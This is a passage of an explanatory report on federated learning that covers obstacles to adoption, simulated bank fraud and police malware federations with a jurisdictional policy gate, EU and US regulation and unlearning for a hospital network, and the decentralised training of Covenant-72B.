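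Kuo and colleagues compared how often twelve challenges came up in the interviews and in the 200 most-cited papers on cross-silo federated learning. The papers concentrated on reducing communication and handling differences between clients' data. Interviewees seldom complained about communication and talked instead about unfamiliarity with the technology, legal requirements, trust between members, and the difficulty of getting decision-makers to commit.

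Some obstacles come up before training starts. One organisation calls a field "address" and another calls it "location", and aligning the two may require approval just to reveal how the data is organised. Decision-makers also tend to ask whether the federated model will be as good as one trained on pooled data, though they often can't legally pool the data to find out. One researcher thought a finance project failed because the researchers had come to want it more than the company did.

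Kuo and colleagues conclude that most research addresses the wrong problems. They have good evidence about why projects fail to start, but weaker evidence about which technical problems matter. One interviewee described datasets of dozens to low hundreds of records per institution, with similarly low computing costs. But at the NNSA laboratories, all three software packages that the team tried had trouble at first with the size of a language model. NVIDIA changed NVFlare to compress messages and use less memory, and Carlson says that memory is no longer a bottleneck. Research on communication was therefore useful to this project, even if a small medical study doesn't need it.

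How often people mention a problem is also a rough measure of how serious it is. Only four of the 21 worked for organisations that own data, and those organisations' decisions determine whether a federation happens.

Some larger projects have since moved ahead. NVIDIA, whose software both of the following projects use, reports that five pharmaceutical companies jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together, in under ten weeks. It also reports that Taiwan's health ministry completed a trial with 16 hospitals and plans to extend it to 100.

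### What five simulated banks gained

Banks have a clear reason to federate fraud detection, because one bank may already know a criminal method that is new to another. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit in a simulation. The team came from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York, Royal Bank of Canada and a security company. They generated 200,000 artificial transactions for each of five simulated banks and gave each bank a different mix of fraud types.

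Between 0.50 and 0.60 per cent of the transactions were fraudulent. A model that called every transaction legitimate would thus be right more than 99 per cent of the time and catch nothing. The researchers used the F1 score instead:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent transactions that the model flags. If there are 1,000 fraudulent transactions and a model flags 1,000 transactions, 900 of them correctly, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9.

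Banks that trained alone reached an average F1 of 0.643. FedAvg reached 0.903 after 20 rounds, and a model trained on the banks' pooled data reached 0.925. Federation closed about 92 per cent of the gap between separate and pooled training. Most of the gain came from types of fraud missing from a bank's own data. FedProx, which is designed to limit client drift, scored no higher than FedAvg.

Differential privacy lowered the F1 score after 100 rounds from 0.920 to 0.879 with an ε of 10, and to 0.791 with an ε of 1. Even 0.791 is well above what the banks achieved alone. However, the guarantee covers single transactions, not all of a customer's payments together.

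The test assumed that all banks were honest and held equal amounts of data. It also generated fraud using fixed rules, whereas real criminals change their methods. Roth and colleagues suggest that secure aggregation could address the assumption of honesty, but it would make a dishonest bank harder to catch.

A larger trial supports the same conclusion. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries international payment messages between banks, tested a shared model with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions. It reports that the model was twice as effective as models trained by single institutions. Swift is an obvious candidate for coordinator because it already connects the banks. Neither result shows how much real fraud a federation would detect.

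### A gate between jurisdictions

Some institutions cannot lawfully contribute certain information to a model that goes abroad, even if a contract fixes who receives it. Proposals for international federations tend to overlook this. RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here’s a Multilateral Alternative* (2026) recommends that Australia and its neighbours train shared models against cyberattacks and disinformation, and says that this would not compromise data sovereignty. The raw data would stay in its home country, but the shared model would take what it learned from that data across borders.

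In *Federated Forensics*, Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for a German police force, designed a system for police agencies with this problem in mind. In their example, a German agency has cases whose material must not contribute to a model that other jurisdictions receive. If the federation has only one shared model, the agency has to leave these cases out, so the model that it and its neighbours use lacks them too, even though using them within the region may be lawful.

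The design has three layers:

1. Local agencies keep the evidence, train on it and send updates to their region.
2. A regional body, such as a state police unit, combines the updates from its agencies. It also operates the policy gate.
3. A national or international body combines what the regions forward.

This is the client-edge-cloud hierarchy again, except that the middle layer can refuse to pass something on.

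In the prototype, each update carries one of two labels, "global" or "regional only". The gate allows "regional only" updates into the regional model but keeps them out of the contribution to the national one. It records every decision in an append-only log. The log stays in the region because the national body would learn from a report of blocked updates that sensitive cases exist.

An agency with both restricted and unrestricted material trains two updates per round, one for each label. A single mixed update would have to carry the stricter label, so the national model would lose the unrestricted part as well. Withanage and colleagues suggest taking the labels from the case categories that agencies already use. Lawyers would decide once for each jurisdiction which categories may leave.

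The national model is then sent back to the regions. A region that withheld no updates passes it on unchanged. A region with restricted updates combines them and averages the result equally with the national model, so its agencies benefit from both. In the prototype, weighting by the number of examples, as FedAvg does, would give the restricted updates only a seventh of the weight, and most of what they contributed would be lost.

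Legal authority determines the choice of the regional layer. An agency has authority over its own cases but cannot limit how far a single shared model spreads. The operator of a global coordinator could block an update, but may belong to another jurisdiction and have no right to make that decision. Where the legal boundary is the national border, two layers are enough.

Agencies could get a similar result by joining two separate federations, one regional and one cross-border. Withanage and colleagues accept this as a legitimate alternative, but object that it doubles the training, that the regional model learns nothing from the wider one, and that each agency still decides for itself what to contribute to each federation.

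### The malware experiment

The prototype simulated four agencies in two regions on one computer. The task was to sort malicious programs from a public dataset into eight families. The researchers declared two of these families restricted and gave examples of them only to agencies A1 and A2 in the first region, where these examples made up a quarter of the data. Each federation trained a small neural network for five rounds, and the researchers repeated every test five times.

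The table compares the gate with three alternatives. It uses macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the malware families in a test.

| Method | A1, own cases | A2, own cases | Restricted families, A1 and A2 | Restricted families, A3 and A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agency trains alone | 0.919 | 0.923 | 0.991 and 0.994 | 0 |
| One federation, restriction ignored | 0.930 | 0.917 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
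| One federation, restricted material left out | 0.632 | 0.626 | 0 | 0 |
| Three layers with the gate | 0.913 | 0.891 | 0.962 | 0 |

The gate blocked all 50 restricted updates and let the other 100 through. In the first region, the resulting model correctly identified 93.0 per cent of the restricted samples. Leaving out the restricted material reduced this to 0 per cent, while ignoring the restriction raised it by 4.4 percentage points. Agencies A3 and A4 recognised the restricted families only when the federation ignored the restriction. They scored about the same on their own cases under every method.

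The gate's perfect record shows that the program applied its rule correctly. The rule checks only the label, and every label in the experiment was right. The regional body has no way to detect a wrong label. If an officer filed a case in the wrong category by mistake, or an agency deliberately mislabeled restricted work to share it with partners abroad, the gate would let the update through and the log would show a proper decision.

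The comparison with 0 per cent also overstates the design's benefit. Withanage and colleagues acknowledge that no model can recognise a family that was missing from its training data. They describe leaving the material out as the only compliant option today, but an agency could also train a second model on its restricted cases for its own use.

In the table, A1 and A2 did better by training alone than by using the gate, both on the restricted families and across all their cases. Even the federation that ignored the restriction hardly improved on separate training. Each agency already had 300 training examples of every family in its own test, so it had little to learn from the others. In the fraud simulation, by contrast, the banks faced types of fraud they had never seen, and training alone worked badly. The malware test shows that using the gate performs only slightly worse than ignoring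 the restriction. It does not show whether police agencies would gain enough from a federation to need a gate, which would require a test like the banks'.

### How restricted material could still get out

The gate checks which data an update was trained on, but not which model the training started from. After the first round, A1 and A2 start from the blended model, which contains knowledge from restricted cases. When they next train on unrestricted data, their updates are still labeled "global" and pass the gate.

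Take a single parameter. The national model has the value 2, and the combined restricted updates have the value 6. Agencies in the first region receive the blend, 4, and those in the second region receive 2. Suppose that nobody learns anything new in the next round and that all agencies send back their full parameters. In the prototype, both regions have equal weight in the national average:

(4 + 2) / 2 = 3

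The national value has moved from 2 towards 6, although no restricted update crossed the border. A quarter of the new value comes from the restricted material. The researchers write that agencies exchange the whole network every round, so the same thing may well have happened in the prototype. In this example, the value would stay at 2 if agencies sent only the change since the start of the round. In a real system, those changes would still depend on a starting point that the restricted material had shifted.

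This is an inference from the published design, and the results partly limit it. A3 and A4 never identified a restricted sample correctly under the gate, so the ability to recognise those families did not spread. But a model can carry traces of its training data without classifying it correctly, and Withanage and colleagues did not try to extract such traces from the national model. The simplest remedy would be for agencies to start each "global" update from the unblended national model, which would require them to keep two models.

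In the experiment, the researchers put all measurements on a common scale using averages from the four agencies' combined training data. Those averages presumably reflected the restricted samples, so some information about these samples also reached every agency without passing through the gate. Withanage and colleagues note that a real federation would not permit this.

Even without examining a model, the regional body can see when agencies take part and how many examples they report, and a long absence may point to a secret operation. Encrypting the updates does not hide this information. A dishonest employee could also copy the regional model and take it across the border.

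### Privacy against later attribution

Police agencies may have to explain years later how a model was developed, perhaps to a court or a defence lawyer. Withanage and colleagues therefore require a record of who contributed what to each version. They stress that the model's output can guide an investigation but cannot serve as evidence, because an update is no longer linked to particular items of evidence.

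Such a record conflicts with the usual privacy protections. With secure aggregation, nobody could later tell which agency had planted a backdoor. The gate would also have to sort updates by label before adding them up, because it could not remove a restricted update from a finished sum.

If each agency applies differential privacy by adding noise to its update before sending it, a signed log can still prove who sent what. But the noise, by design, obscures how the agency's data affected the model.

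Withanage and colleagues reduce the conflict by treating each layer separately. Within a region, the body that combines the updates may have legal authority over the agencies and be allowed to see their contributions, so hiding them from the other agencies may be enough. Noise is easier to justify at the border, where the recipient may be foreign and the regional body has already recorded the individual updates. Flower, the software used for the prototype, offers both protections but applies the same setting to the whole federation, so it cannot yet protect each layer differently.

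The researchers leave open how to preserve attribution at steps that also need privacy protection. The prototype's log, for example, stores the sender, the label, the number of examples and a hash for each update. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a given update is the one the agency sent, but cannot reconstruct the update from it. Somebody would have to keep the update itself for as long as a court might ask for it, and anyone who obtained the stored updates could try to recover the underlying evidence.

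## EU and US rules for a model that keeps changing

Suppose ten hospitals share a model that detects signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. They retrain it every month with federated averaging, and each hospital then adjusts the new version to its own scanners and patients. In a year, the network produces 12 shared versions and 120 local ones. Regulators usually assess one finished version of a medical product and could hardly repeat the assessment every month for every hospital.

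If the network has members in both the European Union and the United States, three sets of rules matter most. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects patients' data, the EU's AI Act covers the system, and US medical device law covers the product. EU medical device law also applies, and may require approval for changes that the AI Act allows.

### Whether updates and models are personal data

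The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable living person. A patient's X-ray clearly qualifies, so each hospital needs a legal basis for training on it, even if the image never leaves the building. Updates and finished models are harder to classify. If they are anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict how the hospitals share or keep them.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set out a test for models in its Opinion 28/2024. As Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models* summarises it, a model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

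- that someone could directly or indirectly identify the people whose data helped create the model
- that someone could extract their personal data from it.

Authorities have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. According to Varytimidou, in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, the EDPB rejects the idea that all such models are anonymous.

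The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish data protection agency published *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a paper on federated learning that does not state official policy. They advise whoever is responsible for the data to ask at the outset whether anyone could extract personal information from the updates that machines exchange. They expect reconstructing the training data to be difficult and to recover only part of it, but they consider local models more revealing than the shared one because each has just learned from a single site's data.

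A hospital's update may therefore be personal data even if the shared model is not. If only three of its patients this month had a certain rare tumour, their images may visibly change the update but barely affect the average of ten updates. The keyboard studies showed that updates can reveal training data, so the network should treat both updates and models as personal data until tests show otherwise. It should also repeat the tests, because evidence that January's model is anonymous does not prove that June's is.

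The EDPB's Opinion is less helpful to hospitals than to most developers. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the Opinion does not cover data protection impact assessments or special category data, which includes health data. The EDPB accepts "legitimate interests" as a possible legal basis for training AI models, but a hospital also needs one of the grounds in Article 9 of the GDPR for using health data.

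The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would amend the definition of personal data. The data protection authorities responded in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026*, adopted on 10 February 2026. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July.

### When hospitals are joint controllers

A controller decides why and how to process personal data. Under Article 26 of the GDPR, organisations that decide this together are joint controllers. The ten hospitals are probably joint controllers for the training, since they jointly chose its purpose (a lung cancer model) and its means (the type of model, the data fields, the coordinator and the schedule). Each hospital remains the sole controller of its ordinary patient records.

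Hospitals can be joint controllers under EU law even if none of them sees another's X-rays. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching from door to door, the EU's Court of Justice held that joint controllers need not all have access to the data. Keeping the images at each site therefore reduces the risk to patients but does not release the other hospitals from responsibility.

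Joint controllers must agree on who does what, such as who informs patients and who answers their requests, and must make the main points of the agreement available to patients. Patients can still exercise their rights against any of the controllers. Someone treated at hospital A could send a request to hospital B, which has never held that person's records, so the hospitals need a way to pass on requests.

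A company that runs the coordinator strictly on the hospitals' instructions is a processor, which acts on a controller's behalf. If it also uses the updates to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use. The EDPS and the Spanish agency do not discuss joint control in their paper, so a network has to work out for itself how the general rules apply to federated learning.

### Who counts as the provider under the AI Act

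The AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider. Article 3(3) defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a network that never sells its model can still have a provider.

If the hospitals set up an association that releases the model under its own name, the association is the provider under the Act's definition, regardless of whose data trained the model. The same applies to a company that releases the model under its own name. In either case, the hospitals are deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system, even though they helped train the model. But if each hospital puts its adjusted version into service under its own name, each could be a provider, and the network would need ten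 sets of documentation for nearly identical systems.

Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes a provider if it later puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital that starts using the lung cancer model to detect tuberculosis would probably take on a provider's duties for that use.

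EU medical device law requires an outside assessment for most diagnostic software, and AI software that needs one is high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Those uses include the triage of emergency patients, so a hospital that used a model to decide whom to treat first would have to comply by the earlier date.

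### Planned changes and substantial modifications

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes into service and again after every substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

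Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

It is unclear whether this exemption covers the hospital network. Recital 128, which helps interpret the Act, describes continued learning as a system automatically adapting how it works, but in the network people start the retraining each month and decide whether to release the result. The network probably does not need the exemption, because Article 3(23) excludes retraining that the provider planned in the first assessment from the definition of a substantial modification. The plan would have to be specific enough for an assessor to check, so "We will improve the model every month" would not be sufficient.

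The same reasoning applies to local adjustments. If the provider's plan lets each hospital choose, within a tested range, the score at which the model flags an X-ray, a hospital that does so remains a deployer. A hospital that retrains part of the model on its own initiative may be making a substantial modification, which would make it the provider of the modified model.

### Feedback loops between hospitals

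If a system continues to learn, Article 15(4) requires its developers to design it to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops.

Suppose 10,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have lung cancer. The model flags 500 X-rays, including 80 of those with cancer. If doctors order further scans only for flagged patients, the hospital's records will initially list the other 20 cancer patients as healthy. The next round of training then uses the X-rays of a fifth of the cancer patients as examples of healthy lungs, so the model becomes more likely to miss similar cancers.

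Federated averaging can spread this error to hospitals that label their X-rays more carefully, and those hospitals cannot inspect the labels that caused it. A second reading of randomly chosen unflagged X-rays would help, but it takes a lot of work because a sample of 500 from the 9,500 unflagged X-rays would contain only about one of their 20 cancers. Waiting six months or a year before training on an X-ray, and checking cancer registries in the meantime, would catch more errors, but the model would learn more slowly about new scanners and patients.

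### Change plans for US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for planned changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. Congress added this procedure to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 2022 as section 515C.

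FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency published a new edition in August 2025 that keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
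- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, of its effects on the others, and of all the changes together.

The plan must also state whether a change is global (the same on every device) or local (different from place to place, for instance to suit a clinic's patients). For a local change, it must explain which local conditions justify the difference. The hospital network needs both, because the monthly shared version is a global change and each hospital's adjustment is a local one. The label, which for software includes the instructions for use, should describe the version a user has, including any site-specific changes.

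If a version fails its tests and the failure cannot be resolved, the manufacturer must record this and not release the version. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and federal law prohibits its sale across state lines.

The AI Act and the FDA's guidance share the idea of approving changes in advance but differ in the details.

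| | EU AI Act | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the plan | The provider | The manufacturer |
| When | At the first conformity assessment | With an application to market the device |
| Which changes it can cover | Those the provider determined in advance | Specific changes within the device's intended use |
| Automatic and manual updates | Article 43(4) covers systems that "continue to learn" | Both, if the plan says which is which |
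| Local changes | No separate rule | The plan must justify and describe them |
| A change outside the plan | New assessment if the change is substantial | Usually a new application |

The FDA's 2024 guidance gives no figure for how many authorised devices have a plan. Plans are optional, as the agency stressed in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers. Some companies also misunderstand what plans are for. According to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory affairs, an FDA official told a 2025 conference that companies still propose plans for changes that would not need a new application even without a plan.

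### A working protocol for the hospital network

The network could meet most of these requirements with one procedure, described in both its EU technical documentation and its FDA plan. No regulator has approved the version below, and the limits in it are examples.

1. Record. The coordinator gives each shared version a number and records its parent version, the hospitals that took part, the software, the test results and the person who approved it. Each hospital records its local adjustment and which patients' X-rays each version read.
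2. Data checks. Before training, every hospital runs the same program to check image formats, labels and the mix of patients.
3. Shared test. Two of the ten hospitals never train the model. They test every new version on their own X-rays.
4. Site test. Each of the other eight tests the new version, together with its local adjustment, on X-rays that it has kept out of training.
5. Acceptance. The network releases a version only if it meets every limit set in advance.
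6. Staged release. The new version first runs in the background, where doctors don't see its results, then goes into use at two hospitals and finally at the rest.
7. Rollback. Every hospital keeps the previous version and its matching adjustment ready, and can switch back on its own authority.

The EDPS and the Spanish agency note that nobody can compare the data of different sites directly, a weakness that step 2 addresses. They suggest that the coordinator request statistics about each local dataset and that the sites prepare their data in the same way. Statistics on small groups of patients can reveal personal information too, so the hospitals should share only totals for groups above a minimum size.

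The shared test in step 3 means that the network cannot train on data from two of its ten hospitals. The FDA says that test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data, and if all ten hospitals train the model, the network has no such sites left. Rotating the test role among the hospitals would not help, because a hospital that trained the model last year has already influenced it.

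The site tests in step 4 check accuracy at each site, because a version that improves the average may do worse at a hospital with older scanners. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) warns that federated learning can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy.

#### Setting the limits

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. Suppose the original model finds 92 per cent of cancers, and the network accepts a loss of up to 0.5 percentage points from one version to the next. Twelve monthly losses of 0.4 points would all pass, yet the model would then find only 87.2 per cent. A second limit of 1 point below the original would block the update in the third month.

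Small hospitals cannot measure such differences reliably. With 100 cancers in the test set and a true detection rate of 92 per cent, chance typically shifts the measured rate by 2.7 points. Running the old and new versions on the same images reduces this noise but does not remove it. The network could apply the tight limits to the combined results of all ten hospitals and have each site check only for large drops. The hospitals would need to share only the numbers of cancers found and missed, not the images.

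Frequent testing also increases the risk of approving a worse version. If each worse version has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the network tests 12 of them in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46 per cent. Engineers may also begin to choose settings that happen to suit the test images. The hospitals should therefore keep these images away from the engineers, report only the results, and replace old images regularly. Retraining every three months would reduce both risks and leave time to collect more cancer cases for each test.

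#### Release and rollback

A staged release quickly reveals some faults but not others. If the model normally flags 5 per cent of X-rays, a hospital that takes 1,000 in a week expects about 50 flags, give or take 7. A count of 90 should stop the release immediately. But a missed cancer may take months to come to light, and by then the network will have released several more versions. The hospitals can use the record in step 1 to find the patients whose X-rays the faulty version read and have a doctor check them again.

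Rollback has to restore both the model version and the adjustment that a hospital tested with it. If a hospital goes back to the May version but keeps the adjustment made for June, it runs a combination that nobody has tested. The plan should also list rollback as a permitted change and explain how the hospitals will update the label, so that rolling back does not depart from the plan.

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer with reason to believe that a high-risk system poses a risk to health must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. This is one reason to let each hospital switch the model off without the coordinator. After a rollback, the hospitals should exclude labels influenced by the faulty version from later training, or the same fault may return.

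### What happens when a hospital withdraws

A hospital that leaves the network can stop sending updates immediately, but its past contribution stays in the shared model, in every local version derived from that model and, if its results helped set them, in the acceptance limits. Federated unlearning methods are designed to remove a client's influence from a trained model.

Simple subtraction does not work. Suppose three hospitals with equal weight train a model with one parameter. The value 0 suits the data of hospitals A and B, and 6 suits C's. In each round, every hospital moves the parameter halfway from the shared value to the value that suits its own data.

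| | Update from A | Update from B | Update from C | New shared value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 1 |
| Round 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 | 1.5 |

C then withdraws. The coordinator subtracts C's share of both rounds, (3 + 2.5) / 3 = 1.83, and gets −0.33. If C had never taken part, the value would have stayed at 0. The subtraction removes too much because A and B were responding to C's first update in round 2, and their responses remain in the model.

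Another option is to continue training without C. The value then halves every round, falling from 1.5 to about 0.05 after five rounds. But this works only where the other hospitals' data moves the parameter back. If a second parameter responds only to a rare tumour that C alone treats, A and B send updates of zero for it, and C's influence on it remains however long they train. Rare cases are also the most likely to identify a patient.

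Only retraining without C's data reliably removes its influence. The network can restart from the last version of the model that C had not yet influenced, if it kept one, but then has to repeat all the later training. If C was a founding member, the network has to start from the beginning. Faster unlearning methods only approximate the result of retraining. Some use stored updates to estimate how training would have gone without C, but they can't do this if secure aggregation hid those updates from the coordinator.

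A simpler solution is to use the monthly schedule and train each version from scratch, or from a public model that none of the hospitals has influenced. C's contribution then disappears with the next release, whereas it may never disappear completely if each version starts from the previous one. Training from scratch takes more computing time, but the network can weigh the extra time before the first hospital joins.

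No method can recall copies of the model that have left the network or undo diagnoses made with it. A test that finds no traces of C's data does not prove that none remain. The network must also block rollback to versions that contain C's contribution, or an emergency rollback could restore it.

Whether the law requires removal depends on why the hospital or patient wants it. Earlier training does not become unlawful when a hospital leaves or a patient withdraws consent under Article 7 of the GDPR. After a patient withdraws consent, however, the hospital must stop any processing that relied on it. An erasure request under Article 17 may extend to the model if it contains the patient's personal data, with exceptions that include public health and some research.

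Opinion 28/2024 also covers how unlawful training affects later use of a model, as CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* notes. Under the opinion, an authority may order the model deleted, so one hospital without a valid legal basis could put the model at risk for the other nine.

Removing a hospital's contribution also changes the model's performance, so the new version has to pass the same tests as any other. If neither the EU documentation nor the FDA plan covers removal, the network may need a new assessment or a new application before it can use that version. Until then, it would have to keep using the old version or switch the system off.

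### Where the rules expect a single developer

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its training data for gaps and possible biases. An association that acts as provider for the ten hospitals cannot look at the X-rays. It can require each hospital to run the association's checks and report the results, but must trust the hospital to do so honestly. The Act does not specify how much a provider may rely on such reports.

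The FDA's guidance is similarly written for a manufacturer that controls its data. The manufacturer has to show that nobody can use the test images for training, but in the network, ten hospitals keep these images on their own computers. Even a trusted execution environment could not rule out that a hospital had already used the same images in an earlier round.

Record-keeping rules also fit a federation poorly. Article 18 of the AI Act requires a provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years, and the FDA expects a manufacturer to keep records for the expected life of the device and for at least two years. But the GDPR does not allow the hospitals to keep personal data longer than necessary. The network can reduce this conflict by keeping test results, approvals and hashes for the full period and deleting old updates and parameters once it no longer needs them for rollback or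 investigations.

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance has a rule for a hospital that stops contributing to the training but wants to keep using the model. The hospital would still be a deployer and would depend on the rest of the network for corrections. The network's agreement has to specify whether such a hospital still receives new versions, who tests them on its patients, and when it must stop using the last version it received. It should also name one organisation as provider and manufacturer and give that organisation the power to stop a release everywhere. Each hospital would remain responsible for the patient data it trains on.

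## Covenant-72B: training a language model with strangers' computers

Google, the hospitals and the nuclear laboratories all train on data that somebody wants to keep private, but Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, was trained on public web text. The scarce resource was computing power, and the project accepted it from strangers.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training run, which the company Covenant AI organised and reported in March 2026. The participants, called peers, could join and leave freely, and a blockchain network called Bittensor paid them in cryptocurrency. Together they pre-trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

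Each peer needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 processors, which are made for data centres, not home computers. Each round used contributions from at most 20 peers and 16.9 on average, and at least 70 different peers took part over the run's 6,190 rounds. At the reported 21 minutes per round, those rounds would take about three months without interruption. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) reports small tests of a method that would need less hardware because each machine trains only one block of the model.

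Covenant-72B thus had as few participants as a cross-silo federation, but the organisers knew as little about them as a coordinator knows about phones.

### Many local steps and one exchange

Machines that train a model together in a data centre usually exchange gradients after every training step. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers introduced in 2023, makes them exchange far less often:

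1. Every peer starts from the same shared parameters.
2. Each peer takes a fixed number of training steps on its own portion of the data. The method it uses for these steps is the inner optimiser.
3. Each peer subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient, which is the same as an update with the sign reversed.
4. The peers average their pseudo-gradients.
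5. A second method, the outer optimiser, uses the average to change the shared parameters.

The simplest outer optimiser has one setting, the outer learning rate α:

new shared value = old shared value − α × average pseudo-gradient

Suppose a shared parameter is 2.0 and three peers end their local steps at 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.3. If α is 1, the new value is 1.7, the average of the three peers' values. FedAvg with equally weighted clients is therefore a special case of DiLoCo. If α is 0.65, the parameter moves only to about 1.8.

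According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, the original DiLoCo experiments produced much better models when the outer optimiser had momentum, which carries part of each change over into the next. Covenant-72B used no outer momentum, and its α was 1 for roughly the first 110,000 local steps, so during that time its peers were in effect running FedAvg on compressed updates. When progress stalled, Covenant-72B's developers lowered α to 0.65, which helped.

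The algorithm is close to FedAvg, but the peers have no private data, so this is hardly federated learning by the 2019 definition. Covenant AI could prepare the text centrally and assign pieces of it to the peers. No peer had to specialise in one kind of text, so client drift was probably a smaller problem than among phones or hospitals. The updates did not need protection either. Each peer published its own where all the others could read it, which made it possible to inspect every contribution without the conflict that secure aggregation creates. Dishonest participants are still a problem, as in federated learning, and a severe one because anyone may join.

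### What a peer has to send

At 16 bits each, 72 billion values total 144 gigabytes, which would take 3.2 hours to upload at 100 megabits per second. Covenant's peers took 30 local steps in 20 minutes, or one every 40 seconds, so exchanging this much data after every step would have left their processors idle nearly all the time.

DiLoCo reduces the number of exchanges by a factor of 30 here. SparseLoCo, the variant that Covenant-72B used, also makes each exchange smaller. It divides the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each chunk by absolute value. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the chunk.

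The peer keeps a record of what it did not send and adds 95 per cent of it to the next round's values. Suppose a chunk has four values, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the peer may send only one. Ignoring the rounding to 2 bits, it sends 0.5 and keeps the rest. If training gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 in the next round, the second value becomes 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.585. That is now the largest, so the peer sends it. Small changes that persist are therefore eventually sent. Lidin and colleagues write that this avoids any loss of information, which is slightly too strong, because a value that never gets sent loses half its size in about 14 rounds.

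Lidin and colleagues report a compression factor of more than 146, which holds only in comparison with 32-bit values. Applied to 144 gigabytes, this factor would leave about 1 gigabyte, which would take 80 seconds to upload. One chunk takes up 64 × 14 = 896 bits after compression. Before compression, it takes up 131,072 bits at 32 bits per value (146 times as much) or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per value (73 times as much).

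| What one peer uploads | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| All values at 32 bits | 288 GB | 6.4 hours |
| All values at 16 bits | 144 GB | 3.2 hours |
| Compressed values | about 2 GB | about 160 seconds |

The savings are still very large, but the reported communication time is hard to reconcile with them. The paper gives an average of 70 seconds per round, with upload speeds of up to 110 megabits per second and download speeds of up to 500. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes takes 145 seconds, and downloading the contributions of up to 19 other peers, about 38 gigabytes, takes another ten minutes. Processors would then be busy about 62 per cent of the time, not the reported 94.5 per cent.

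The unit may be a misprint. At 110 and 500 megabytes per second, the two transfers would take 18 and 76 seconds, much closer to the reported time. But the peers would then have had connections several times faster than those of most households and many offices.

### How unknown peers earn a place in the average

A network that pays for contributions attracts people who would like the payment without the work. They could send random numbers, copy another peer's update or register several times. Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet to find them. In each round:

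1. Every peer trains on the pieces of text assigned to it. Some pieces go to more than one peer.
2. It uploads its compressed pseudo-gradient to storage at Cloudflare, an internet services company.
3. A program called the validator quickly checks all submissions, for example to see whether a peer is still working from the current model.
4. For some of the peers, the validator applies the contribution to the model and measures how far the loss falls on a few small batches of text.
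5. It makes this measurement both on text assigned to the peer and on other text. A peer whose contribution helps more with the other text gets a negative score.
6. The validator adds the results to a running ranking, which uses a rating system designed for multiplayer games, and selects up to 20 contributions.
7. All peers download the selected contributions and apply their average, so everyone has the same model again.

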